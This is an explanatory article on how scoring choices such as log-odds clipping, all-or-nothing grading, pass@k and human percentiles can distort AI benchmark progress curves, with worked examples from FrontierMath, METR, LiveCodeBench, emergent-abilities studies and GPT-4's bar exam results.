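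Small tests give noisy scores even far from 0% and 100%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI holds out the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The 30-point gap is not statistically significant, and memorization would produce a gap in the opposite direction.

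Scores of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so plotting them requires replacing them with less extreme values, which is called clipping. The choice of replacement values can make an acceleration appear or disappear. According to LLM Reference, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the revised Tier 4 in a run that began on 29 September 2026, a month after Astra's.

| Treatment of the perfect score | Log-odds | Gain over Astra |
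|---|---|---|
| Count it as 40.5 out of 41 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Clip it at 99% | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Clip it at 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.2 |

Progress averaged about half a unit a month over the preceding 14 months. The two models differed by one problem, but depending on the treatment, the pace between them was either a little above that average or almost seven times it.

The same thing happens at the floor. In July 2025, Wolf found that most leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, scored 0% on Tier 4. Clipping these scores at 1% puts the models 1.9 units below o4-mini, and clipping at 0.1% puts them 4.2 units below it. If a trend starts with several zeros, the clipping value can determine most of its slope.

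Fitting a logistic regression to the numbers of right and wrong answers is a better way to estimate a trend, because it avoids clipping. A result of 41 out of 41 then counts as evidence that ability is high, but doesn't determine how high. The clipped values are needed only for drawing the chart, where an arrow pointing off the edge would be more accurate.

### Tests that mix easy and hard questions

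The Rasch model describes individual questions, but a benchmark score averages over many. If the questions differ widely in difficulty, the log-odds of the average don't rise linearly with ability, even when each question follows a logistic curve.

Suppose half the questions on a test have a difficulty of -4 and the other half a difficulty of +4. The five models of the steady example take it:

| Year | Score on easy half | Score on hard half | Total score | Log-odds of total | Gain |
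|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.03% | 25.0% | -1.10 | |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.2% | 44.2% | -0.23 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 11.9% | 55.8% | +0.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 50.0% | 75.0% | +1.10 | 0.86 |

The total score nearly stalls around 50%, because the models have finished the easy questions and can't yet do the hard ones, and then rises quickly again. Converting the total to log-odds doesn't remove the plateau, because it is in the middle of the range, far from either limit. But the log-odds for the easy and hard halves, calculated separately, each rise by exactly 2 units a year.

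A smooth spread of difficulties usually distorts the curve's shape less, but it still flattens the curve. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units, the log-odds of the total score rise only about 0.6 times as fast as ability near the midpoint. A log-odds gain of 6 units on such a test could reflect a gain of 10 units in ability. So even gains in log-odds aren't directly comparable between tests.

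FrontierMath's lower tiers, for example, deliberately mix problems of different difficulty. henry describes Tier 1 as roughly hard undergraduate or olympiad mathematics, Tier 2 as advanced graduate level and Tier 3 as early doctoral research. If the tiers form separate clusters of difficulty, a combined score could rise more slowly between clusters even while ability improves at a constant rate.

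### Are gains moving to harder tasks?

Splitting results by difficulty helps, but the separate curves are easy to misread in percentages. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case of this using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models on tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. It groups the tasks by human completion time and measures how fast models' success rates rose in each group before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

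They then fitted a Rasch model with a single ability that rose over time and a fixed difficulty for each task. The last column shows the rates of improvement this model predicts for the later period. All figures are percentage points per year.

| Human completion time | Before | After | After, predicted from one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
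| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

Before September 2024, scores rose fastest on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes. Afterwards they rose fastest on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, where the rate went from 6 to 37 points a year. This does not necessarily mean that models developed a particular talent for longer work, because a single rising ability also predicts that the 15-to-60-minute group would improve fastest in the later period, at 38.8 points a year.

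This happens because the S-curve from section 1 is steepest at 50%. As ability grows, scores on short tasks approach 100% and rise more slowly, while scores on longer tasks climb from near 0% into the steep part of the curve. The fastest-improving group eventually has to shift towards harder tasks, even if ability rises by the same amount every year.

The model fits other groups less well. For tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, it predicts a gain of 31.3 points a year, but the actual gain was 17, a larger error than on the longest tasks. A practical ceiling below 100% might explain some of this error. The comparison also covers only how the gains were distributed across tasks, so it doesn't rule out that ability itself started to rise faster in 2024. A faster rise in a single ability would also shift the gains towards harder tasks.

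### A remaining gain on hard problems

On tasks of more than 4 hours, success rates rose by 21 points a year instead of the predicted 12.9. Newer models may have an extra advantage on very hard tasks, but we can't tell from METR's data, because newer models are usually run with newer scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in several steps. In the hardest group, Meng and colleagues found only one model from the later period that had run on a scaffold also used in the earlier period.

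They therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems that models answer without a scaffold. Their data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems. Each problem is labeled easy, medium or hard, and the labels don't depend on how AI models perform. The pooled success rates were 83% on easy problems, 45% on medium and 18% on hard.

The method has two steps. First, they estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone. Then, holding those abilities fixed, they fitted this equation to the hard problems:

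logit p = a × ability - difficulty + δ × later

The variable "later" is 1 for models released from September 2024 on and 0 for the rest. If δ is zero, newer models do as well on hard problems as their results on easier ones would suggest. A positive δ means they do better. The slope a measures how strongly ability affects success on hard problems compared with easier ones.

The data can't reliably determine both a and δ, because a steeper slope on hard problems looks much like an extra gain by the newer, more able models. So the researchers set the slope themselves and tried several values:

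| Assumed slope a | Extra gain δ on hard problems |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | +1.35 |
| 0.83 | +0.74 |
| 1.00 | +0.40 |

They estimated the slope at 0.83 but used the more cautious 1.00 for their main result. A gain of 0.40 log-odds raises a success rate of 18% to about 25%. The gain would disappear only if the slope were about 1.22, meaning that hard problems separated strong models from weak ones more sharply than the other problems did.

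Resampling problems gives a 95% interval of +0.16 to +0.67, and resampling models gives +0.09 to +0.60. Resampling whole model families, such as all of OpenAI's models, gives -0.25 to +0.73, which includes zero. This last test has little power because there are only 11 families, but it is the relevant one for extending the result to a new developer.

Much of the effect depends on OpenAI's 18 models. Without them, the estimate falls from +0.45 to +0.15 (both before a small correction for bias). Removing any other family leaves it between +0.44 and +0.55. Comparing older and newer models within the same family gives a larger gain of +0.52, but without OpenAI that estimate is also weak and its interval includes zero.

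Other checks support a positive effect of uncertain size:

- The gain appears on problems from both contest sites in the data, at +0.79 on Codeforces and +0.30 on AtCoder.
- Restricting the data to problems published after each model's release, to reduce memorization, gives +0.67. Only about 15% of the data remain.
- Moving the cut-off date changes the estimate from +0.20 for a cut-off in spring 2024 to +0.67 for one at the start of 2025.

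This is reasonable evidence that the strongest recent models gained more on hard programming problems than a single ability would predict. It doesn't show why, because models released after September 2024 also had more training and more computing time per answer, and the comparison between reasoning models and others of the same period changed sign when the researchers added missing models. Meng and colleagues also tried many versions of the analysis before settling on one. They limit their claim to competitive programming, where problems are short and a program can check the answer, so it doesn't extend to METR's long tasks.

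When drawing a progress curve, it is useful to plot log-odds separately for easy, medium and hard questions. If the Rasch model holds, the lines are parallel. If the line for hard questions rises faster, no single ability can describe the progress, and the measured pace will depend on the mix of questions.

### The 2022 debate over predictability

A similar problem had led to a much more sweeping claim four years earlier, in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (Vance, 2022). Vance tested whether tasks that improved a lot from one language model to the next would improve a lot again with the model after that. One comparison used three of DeepMind's Gopher models: a small version, one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and one with 280 billion. Across tasks, the correlation between the first gain and the second was about zero. Google's PaLM models gave much the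 same result, with the first gain explaining about 4% of the variation in the second. Vance concluded that recent improvement on a task had no power to predict the next improvement.

Several commenters replied that each task probably follows its own logistic curve. On a given task, a model may be near the floor, on the steep part of the curve or near the plateau. A large gain predicts another large gain only if the middle model is still on the steep part. If the models are so far apart in size that most tasks go through the steep part in a single step, the correlation between successive gains will be close to zero.

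Successive gains can be almost uncorrelated even when scores involve no randomness. For example, three models with abilities of -4, 0 and +4 would score 11.9%, 88.1% and 99.8% on a task with a difficulty of -2, for gains of 76 and 12 points. On a task with a difficulty of +2, the gains would be 12 and 76 points. Across these two tasks and three more with difficulties of -6, 0 and +6, the correlation between first and second gains is -0.07. Yet anyone who knew the abilities and difficulties could predict every score exactly. A zero correlation between gains is therefore weak evidence that progress is unpredictable.

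The logistic curves don't explain everything. When commenters suggested using log-odds, Vance converted the Gopher scores and still found no correlation between a task's first gain and its second. If all tasks had the same slope, they would gain equally in log-odds, apart from noise. Noise should make the correlation negative, because a lucky result for the middle model increases the first gain and reduces the second. Vance therefore argued that noise couldn't explain the lack of correlation. But differences in slope would raise the correlation, since steeper tasks gain more at both steps, and this could roughly cancel the effect of noise. Vance considered a similar cancellation and thought it unlikely to occur every time.

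The floor for guessing may also have affected the results. On MMLU, blind guessing earns 25%, and commenters pointed out that the smaller Gopher models scored close to that. Before converting, Vance subtracted 14 points, the lowest score of any model on any task, so many of the points from guessing stayed in the data. One commenter who set a floor and ceiling for PaLM's scores before converting them found somewhat more predictive power, though it remained low. The writer Gwern also objected that comparing single pairs of models adds too much noise, and that results across many model sizes would be more informative.

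One commenter saw the zero correlation as evidence for a fast takeoff, arguing that if models go from poor performance to a plateau in one step, doing a task at all must take nearly as large a model as doing it as well as possible. But the last Gopher step was a 40-fold increase in parameters, so even a gradual rise could happen within it.

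## Check whether the scoring rule creates the jump

The log-odds in section 3 suit separate questions, each with one chance of success. Many tests require longer answers, such as a ten-digit product or a program that must pass every test case. All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only if every part of the answer is right, which can make steady progress look like a jump.

### From single steps to whole answers

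Suppose an answer takes L steps and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability

p^L

In the steady example, let p be the chance of getting a single step right. An answer with five steps then succeeds this often:

| Year | One step right | All five right | All five right, with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.0000002% | 0.000006% |
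| 1 | 11.9% | 0.002% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 3.1% | 23.7% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 53.0% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 91.3% | 99.8% |

Without retries, the score stays near zero for two years and then rises by 50 points in year 3, although ability rises by 2 units every year. Longer answers delay the rise. A model needs to succeed on 87% of steps to get half of its five-step answers right, and on 99.3% of steps to get half of its 100-step answers right.

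Converting these whole-answer scores straight to log-odds makes things worse. The yearly gains become 9.5, 7.2, 3.6 and 2.2 units, so steady progress looks like a slowdown. We have to undo the scoring rule first. If s is the whole-answer score, then

p = s^(1/L)

A score of 53.0% gives a step success rate of 88.1%, and its log-odds are 2, which is the ability we started with.

### Correlated errors and repairs

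Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right on half of a set of five-step tasks and 10% on the other half. Its average is 50%, but it completes 29.5% of the tasks instead of the 3.1% expected from independent errors, because its errors cluster in the hard tasks. If all the steps in a task succeeded or failed together, the whole-answer score would equal the per-step accuracy, p.

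Language models write their answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk of error, and so rejects the common assumption that every token has the same error rate. With a uniform error rate of 1% per token, 37% of 100-token answers and 0.004% of 1,000-token answers would be fully correct. If the model instead makes errors only at key tokens, and gets each one wrong 20% of the time, 33% of 100-token answers with 5 key tokens are correct, as are 11% of 1,000-token answers with 10. So L should count only the places where the answer is likely to go wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also drops the simple power formula, because errors at different points in an output can be correlated.

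Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors build up. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have been free of mistakes at that point.

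The researchers then edited the record of earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made later. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Earlier mistakes had little effect on models that reason before answering.

If accuracy falls as the task gets longer, p^L is too high when calculated from accuracy on the first step. If one mistake makes later mistakes more likely, p^L is too low when calculated from average accuracy across steps, because many of the failed steps come after the answer is already wrong.

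Models can also repair errors. In the last column of the table, the model detects each failed step and retries it once with the same chance of success, so each step succeeds with probability 1 - (1 - p)². The score rises earlier and more steeply, gaining 69 points in year 3. A better tool for checking work could therefore change both the date and the size of a jump without any change in the model.

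### Success rates too low for the test to show

A test of n questions can't show a success rate between 0 and 1/n. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving each question will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, the same score as a model with no chance at all. All-or-nothing scoring pushes weak models into this range, where they often score zero even as they improve.

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the number of samples must be at least

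n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p) ≈ 3/p

| True success rate | Chance of scoring 0 out of 100 | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (five steps, year 2) | 4% | 95 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.0024% (five steps, year 1) | 99.8% | about 124,000 |

No number of failures can prove that a model's success rate is exactly zero. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so a score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Measuring growth takes far more data than detecting a single success. We need about 23,500 samples from each model to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level.

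Repeated attempts at the same questions can replace new questions only if success is partly random. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each question on any attempt, 30 attempts at each of 100 questions are as good as one attempt at each of 3,000 new questions. But if it always solves one question in 1,000 and never solves the others, repeating the same 100 questions adds no information.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a procedure that samples answers to a question until one or two pass, up to a limit of about 100,000. The researchers trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and found that small models that appeared to score zero succeeded around 0.001% of the time, and that this rate rose steadily with model size.

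From the smaller models, they predicted that the largest would pass 5.99% of attempts on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and it did. That was their most accurate prediction. On a task of guessing films from emojis, the same method overestimated the rate by 19%.

PassUntil estimates the success rate as passes divided by attempts. Stopping at the first pass biases this estimate upward, because a lucky early pass makes it far too high. For a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate would be about 0.7%. Stopping at the second pass and dividing 1 by one less than the number of attempts removes the bias. Fixing the number of attempts in advance also removes it.

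### Pass@k

Many evaluations give a model several attempts and count a question as solved if any of them succeeds. With k independent attempts, the chance of this is

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

This measure can also create a jump. On the five-step task, pass@100 is 0.2% in year 1 and 95.8% in year 2. With a single attempt, the score in year 2 is only 3.1%. Two points on a progress curve are therefore comparable only if they use the same k.

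The average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass@k for a whole test. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 questions, pass@100 is 63%. If it always solves one question and never solves the other 99, its average success rate and pass@100 are both 1%.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compare ways to estimate the measure. If a model solves a question in s of b attempts, and b is at least k, the standard unbiased estimate for that question is

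1 - C(b - s, k) / C(b, k)

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of b. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, this gives a pass@10 of 19.1%.

When k is larger than b, we have to extrapolate. Kazdan and colleagues assume that success rates vary between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fit it to the counts of successes and attempts. They also spend more samples on the hardest questions, because at large k the result depends almost entirely on the success rates near zero. Across their datasets, their estimates were much closer to the results from 10,000 attempts per question than those from the usual method, which extends a straight line on logarithmic axes. Their method assumes that attempts at a question are independent and have a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't cover models that learn from feedback between attempts.

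### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Published charts showed model families scoring near zero or at chance on a task until they reached a certain size, after which their scores rose sharply. Such jumps worried safety researchers, because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

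The idea that the choice of metric can create an apparent jump comes mainly from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). Earlier work had noticed that accuracy could jump while a model's underlying prediction error fell smoothly. The 2023 paper turned this observation into testable predictions. If the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, accuracy on an L-token answer should follow p^L and appear to jump, while the number of wrong tokens should fall smoothly.

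To test this, they had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. They also enlarged the test sets and found that even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy, which fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. They acknowledged that errors aren't independent, but the formula still matched the overall pattern.

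The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. By an automatic measure, at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergent abilities. Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities included only 4 metrics, and two of them accounted for over 92% of the cases. One of these, exact string match, requires the output to be identical to the correct answer. The other, multiple choice grade, gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. Both are very common in BIG-Bench, so some of this concentration would exist even if the choice of metric had no effect.

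Changing the metric on the same tasks gives stronger evidence. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced multiple choice grade with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

In a third test, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any:

- Networks that compress and reconstruct images improved smoothly by average error. Counting only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff produced a jump.
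- Models that classify handwritten characters improved gradually on single images but abruptly when they had to classify several in a row correctly.
- Small networks that read handwritten digits showed the same pattern on sets of up to ten digits.

These experiments show that the choice of metric can create a jump, but not that it created every reported jump. In their preprint, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published later that year, they changed this to "possibly responsible for some" and stressed that language models might still have real emergent abilities.

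### Jumps on continuous scores

Hu and colleagues object that a smooth alternative metric doesn't explain the sudden rise in the metric that people care about. Their own approach keeps the original pass-or-fail rule and measures it more finely. Their axis also removes the effect of L. If s = p^L, then

ln(-ln s) = ln L + ln(-ln p)

Changing the number of steps shifts this curve up or down without bending it. If all steps improve according to the standard scaling law, a plot of ln(-ln s) against the logarithm of model size is a straight line. If some steps improve more slowly than others, they eventually limit the overall success rate, and progress on this axis slows down. Yet on five of eight unusual pattern-following tasks, progress sped up, which multi-step scoring can't explain under these assumptions. The evidence is thin, however. Each task had only 20 questions, and the smallest models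 had no successes on the other three tasks.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared their scores with their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, accuracy stayed near the 25% guessing rate until loss fell to about 2.2. The Chinese exam C-Eval and two sets of maths word problems, one in English and one in Chinese, had similar thresholds. On MMLU and C-Eval, the trend in the probability of the correct answer changed at the same loss as the trend in accuracy. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so this is evidence of a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump.

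The Brier score also improved faster after the threshold, but it had already been improving before. That earlier improvement may not reflect any knowledge. Lower scores are better, and on a four-option question, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident in its guesses.

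On a multiple-choice test, a model can give the right option a higher probability than before and still switch to a wrong answer. This happens if the right option rises from 10% to 20% while a wrong one rises from 9% to 25%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in five model families on twelve benchmarks. On one science exam, the log-probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with training compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the probability was measured relative to the listed options only. The Brier score did not restore the correlation, and accuracy weakened it further. The log-probability of the right answer is therefore a better starting point for forecasting than the Brier score.

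### Results that split between training runs

Developers usually train only one model of each size, so a jump between sizes may partly reflect luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers. Each used a different random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, some runs mostly succeeded and others mostly failed, with few in between.

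The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, so the average over all the seeds changed fairly smoothly, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model at each size could see a jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on the seed.

The split remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest error on any token in the answer. They also ran a test with the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, resetting part of it in 80 different ways and training each version further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, the runs split into one cluster with accuracy near 0% and another with 25% or more. This split was also statistically significant on a continuous loss measure (p < 0.001). With more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 runs scored around or above chance. The clusters differed mainly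 in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the jump was real but didn't necessarily reflect a gain in knowledge.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied training runs with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On simple tasks such as repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and on average earlier in larger models. It coincided with new attention patterns, which control what earlier tokens a model draws on. Copying these patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the model had really changed internally.

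However, their main results each follow a single prompt. If 1,000 questions each jump at a different time, the average score can still rise smoothly. This may be why large comparisons look smoother. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about -0.95 between prediction error on text and benchmark scores across 31 models.

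The two sets of findings are compatible. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes, metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all. The clearest real jumps come from small models and narrow tasks, so we can't infer from them how often a jump on a major benchmark is real.

### When the scoring rule is also the training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward is all-or-nothing, a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A success rate of 0.1% instead of 0% therefore affects what the model can learn, even though a small test can't detect the difference.

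*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested several refined training methods on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. All of them failed, but adding easier examples to the training data worked without any change to the training algorithm.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied tiny models playing puzzle games in which they had to learn to switch tools when the usual one kept failing. Across 210 training runs that started with various low rates of switching, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned to for all nine, and 19 fell in between. The researchers read the chance of switching directly from the model's probabilities and counted a rule as learned if that chance rose by more than 5 points, so the split was not caused by a scoring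 rule that demanded perfect answers.

Training used groups of attempts at the same problem. The model could learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switched and won, and the chance of that is the pass@k formula with k equal to the group size. Half of the runs took off when the starting model's success rate implied about 35 such groups over the whole run. One in ten took off with 10 groups, and nine in ten with 80. With 16 attempts per group, it takes about 2,200 groups to get 35 successful ones at a success rate of 0.1%, and about 22,000 at 0.01%. The threshold of 35 applies to these small models and changed with the training settings, but the example shows how two models that both score 0% on a test can have very different chances of learning the skill in training.

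*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a jump in a larger model, Qwen3-4B. The model had to solve puzzles by writing programs in an unfamiliar language, and at first it solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Rewarding it for the share of test cases passed helped for about 100 training steps, but fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test. The researchers then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

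Here the all-or-nothing rule partly caused a real change. The partial-credit score gave little warning because it had levelled off long before the model found the full solution.

### How to rescore a jump

If a progress curve shows a jump on an all-or-nothing test, we can check it in four steps:

1. Keep the models' outputs and score the same outputs again with partial credit, such as the share of steps right or test cases passed. If the model's probabilities are available, use the log-probability of the correct answer.
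2. If only whole-answer scores exist, calculate s^(1/L) for several plausible values of L. This is a rough correction, since it assumes independent steps.
3. Take more samples where success rates are low, and show a score of zero as a range from 0 to about 3/n.
4. Plot the original and the rescored curve together, with the same number of attempts and the same tools for every model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, including separating tasks by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them. It also suggests looking for measures inside the model that change before the visible jump.

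Partial credit has its own floor to correct for, because a program that always answers "no" may pass half of the test cases. Edit distance removes the effect of L, but the step success rate still follows an S-curve, so we need to convert it to log-odds. If the jump disappears after these corrections, the scoring rule probably created it. If it remains, ability may have jumped, although noise or a long gap between releases could produce the same pattern.

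### A jump in usefulness

A jump that comes from the scoring rule can still matter to users. Suppose a five-step job takes a worker 60 minutes, checking an AI's attempt takes 10, and the AI has probability p of getting each step right. If any mistake means the worker has to redo the whole job, the expected time with AI is 10 + 60(1 - p^5) minutes. If the worker can fix each wrong step in 12 minutes, the expected time is 10 + 60(1 - p) minutes.

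| Year | Minutes if any mistake means starting again | Minutes if the worker fixes wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 69 |
| 1 | 70 | 63 |
| 2 | 68 | 40 |
| 3 | 38 | 17 |
| 4 | 15 | 11 |

If a mistake means starting the job again, AI wastes time until year 2 and saves 22 minutes per job in year 3. Its usefulness jumps even though its ability grows at the usual pace. If the worker can fix individual steps, AI becomes useful a year earlier. Whole-answer scoring is right for the first kind of job, while partial credit is more accurate for the second.

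A useful way to forecast the whole-answer score is to extend the trend in step success and calculate the score from it. A safety team that tracked only completed five-step cyberattacks would see the success rate rise from 3% in year 2 to 53% in year 3. If it also tracked single steps, it would already see a 50% success rate per step in year 2.

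## Undo the distortion in human percentiles

A percentile gives the share of a human group that a model outscores. If F(x) is the share of people whose ability is below x, a model with ability x is at percentile 100 × F(x). F rises steeply where many people have similar abilities and slowly where few do. A small gain in ability therefore moves a model past many people in the middle of the human range but almost none near either end.

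Suppose human ability on the steady example's scale follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Year | Underlying ability | Human percentile | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -4 | 0.003 | |
| 1 | -2 | 2.3 | 2.3 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0 | 47.7 points |
| 3 | +2 | 97.7 | 47.7 points |
| 4 | +4 | 99.997 | 2.3 points |

The models cross nearly the whole human range between years 1 and 3. In year 4 they improve as much as before, but only about one person in 32,000 is still ahead of them, and few exams have enough candidates to include that person. With 330 contestants, the highest percentile below 100 is 99.7, which corresponds to an ability of about +2.7. Once a model passes the best contestant, its percentile stays at 100 however much it improves.

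Going from the 2.3rd to the 97.7th percentile means gaining four standard deviations of human ability, so the time it takes depends on how much people differ. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the same models would make the climb in one year. If it were 2, they would need four years. A fast rise through the percentiles can therefore mean that AI is improving quickly or that people are similar in ability.

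If human ability is normal, we can undo the curve with

z = Φ⁻¹(P / 100)

where P is the percentile, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the distance from the human average in standard deviations. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 51st adds 0.025 to z, and moving from the 98th to the 99th adds 0.27, about eleven times as much. Rounding also matters more near the top, since a reported "99th percentile" covers values of z from 2.2 to 2.6.

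### The bar exam

The best-known case is the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Its maximum score is 400, half from multiple-choice questions and half from essays. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-3.5 a score of 213, around the 10th percentile, and GPT-4 a score of 298, around the 90th. GPT-4 scored 85 points higher, which is 21% of the exam's scale but about 80 percentile points.

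Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of GPT-4's 90th-percentile figure. OpenAI had cited none, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The figure matched an unofficial chart from Illinois's February exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking the exam.

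Martínez compared four groups. The February and July columns below come from Illinois data. The other two are estimates that assume normally distributed scores, and the last group includes only people who scored at least 270, the most common pass mark.

| Exam score | February | July | First-time candidates | Those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 260 | 44 | 27 | 22 | 0 |
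| 280 | 73 | 48 | 41 | 15 |
| 300 | 90 | 70 | 64 | 48 |
| 320 | 98 | 90 | 82 | 74 |
| 340 | 99+ | 99 | 93 | 90 |

Among February candidates, raising a score from 260 to 280 adds 29 percentile points, while raising it from 320 to 340 adds at most 2. If GPT-4's successor had gained another 85 points, it would have scored 383 but risen only about 10 percentile points, which would have looked like a sharp slowdown on a percentile chart.

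GPT-4's score of 298 is at the 68th percentile of July candidates, the 62nd of first-time candidates and the 45th of those who passed. Its gain over GPT-3.5 shrinks from 80 percentile points to 67, 60 and 45 respectively. The date on which AI overtook the typical candidate depends on the group, because GPT-4 scored above the median first-time candidate but below the median candidate who passed. For first-time candidates, the percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 exam points, so the gain was about 2.4 standard deviations. That is a large improvement, and unlike a gain in percentiles, its size doesn't depend on where in the range it occurs.

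Small differences in method can also produce large differences in percentile. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with a bare prompt and 79.5% with worked examples and clearer instructions. That 8.6-point gain moved it from the 64th percentile to the 87th among first-time candidates, and from the 48th to the 82nd among those who passed.

The essay score is less certain than the rest. The original graders compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guide, reported no training in bar exam grading, and at first knew which essays the model had written. If they were too generous, the total of 298 and every percentile based on it are too high.

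Some exams report only a few grades, so percentiles based on them rise in artificial steps. US high-school students take Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which are graded from 1 to 5. In biology, a 5 covers everyone from the 85th percentile to the 100th. OpenAI's chart plotted the lower end of that range, so GPT-4's 5 appears as the 85th percentile, and no later model could have placed higher in biology on that chart. In English literature, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got a 2, which covers the 8th to the 22nd percentile, so any improvement within that range is invisible.

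### Exams and contests since GPT-4

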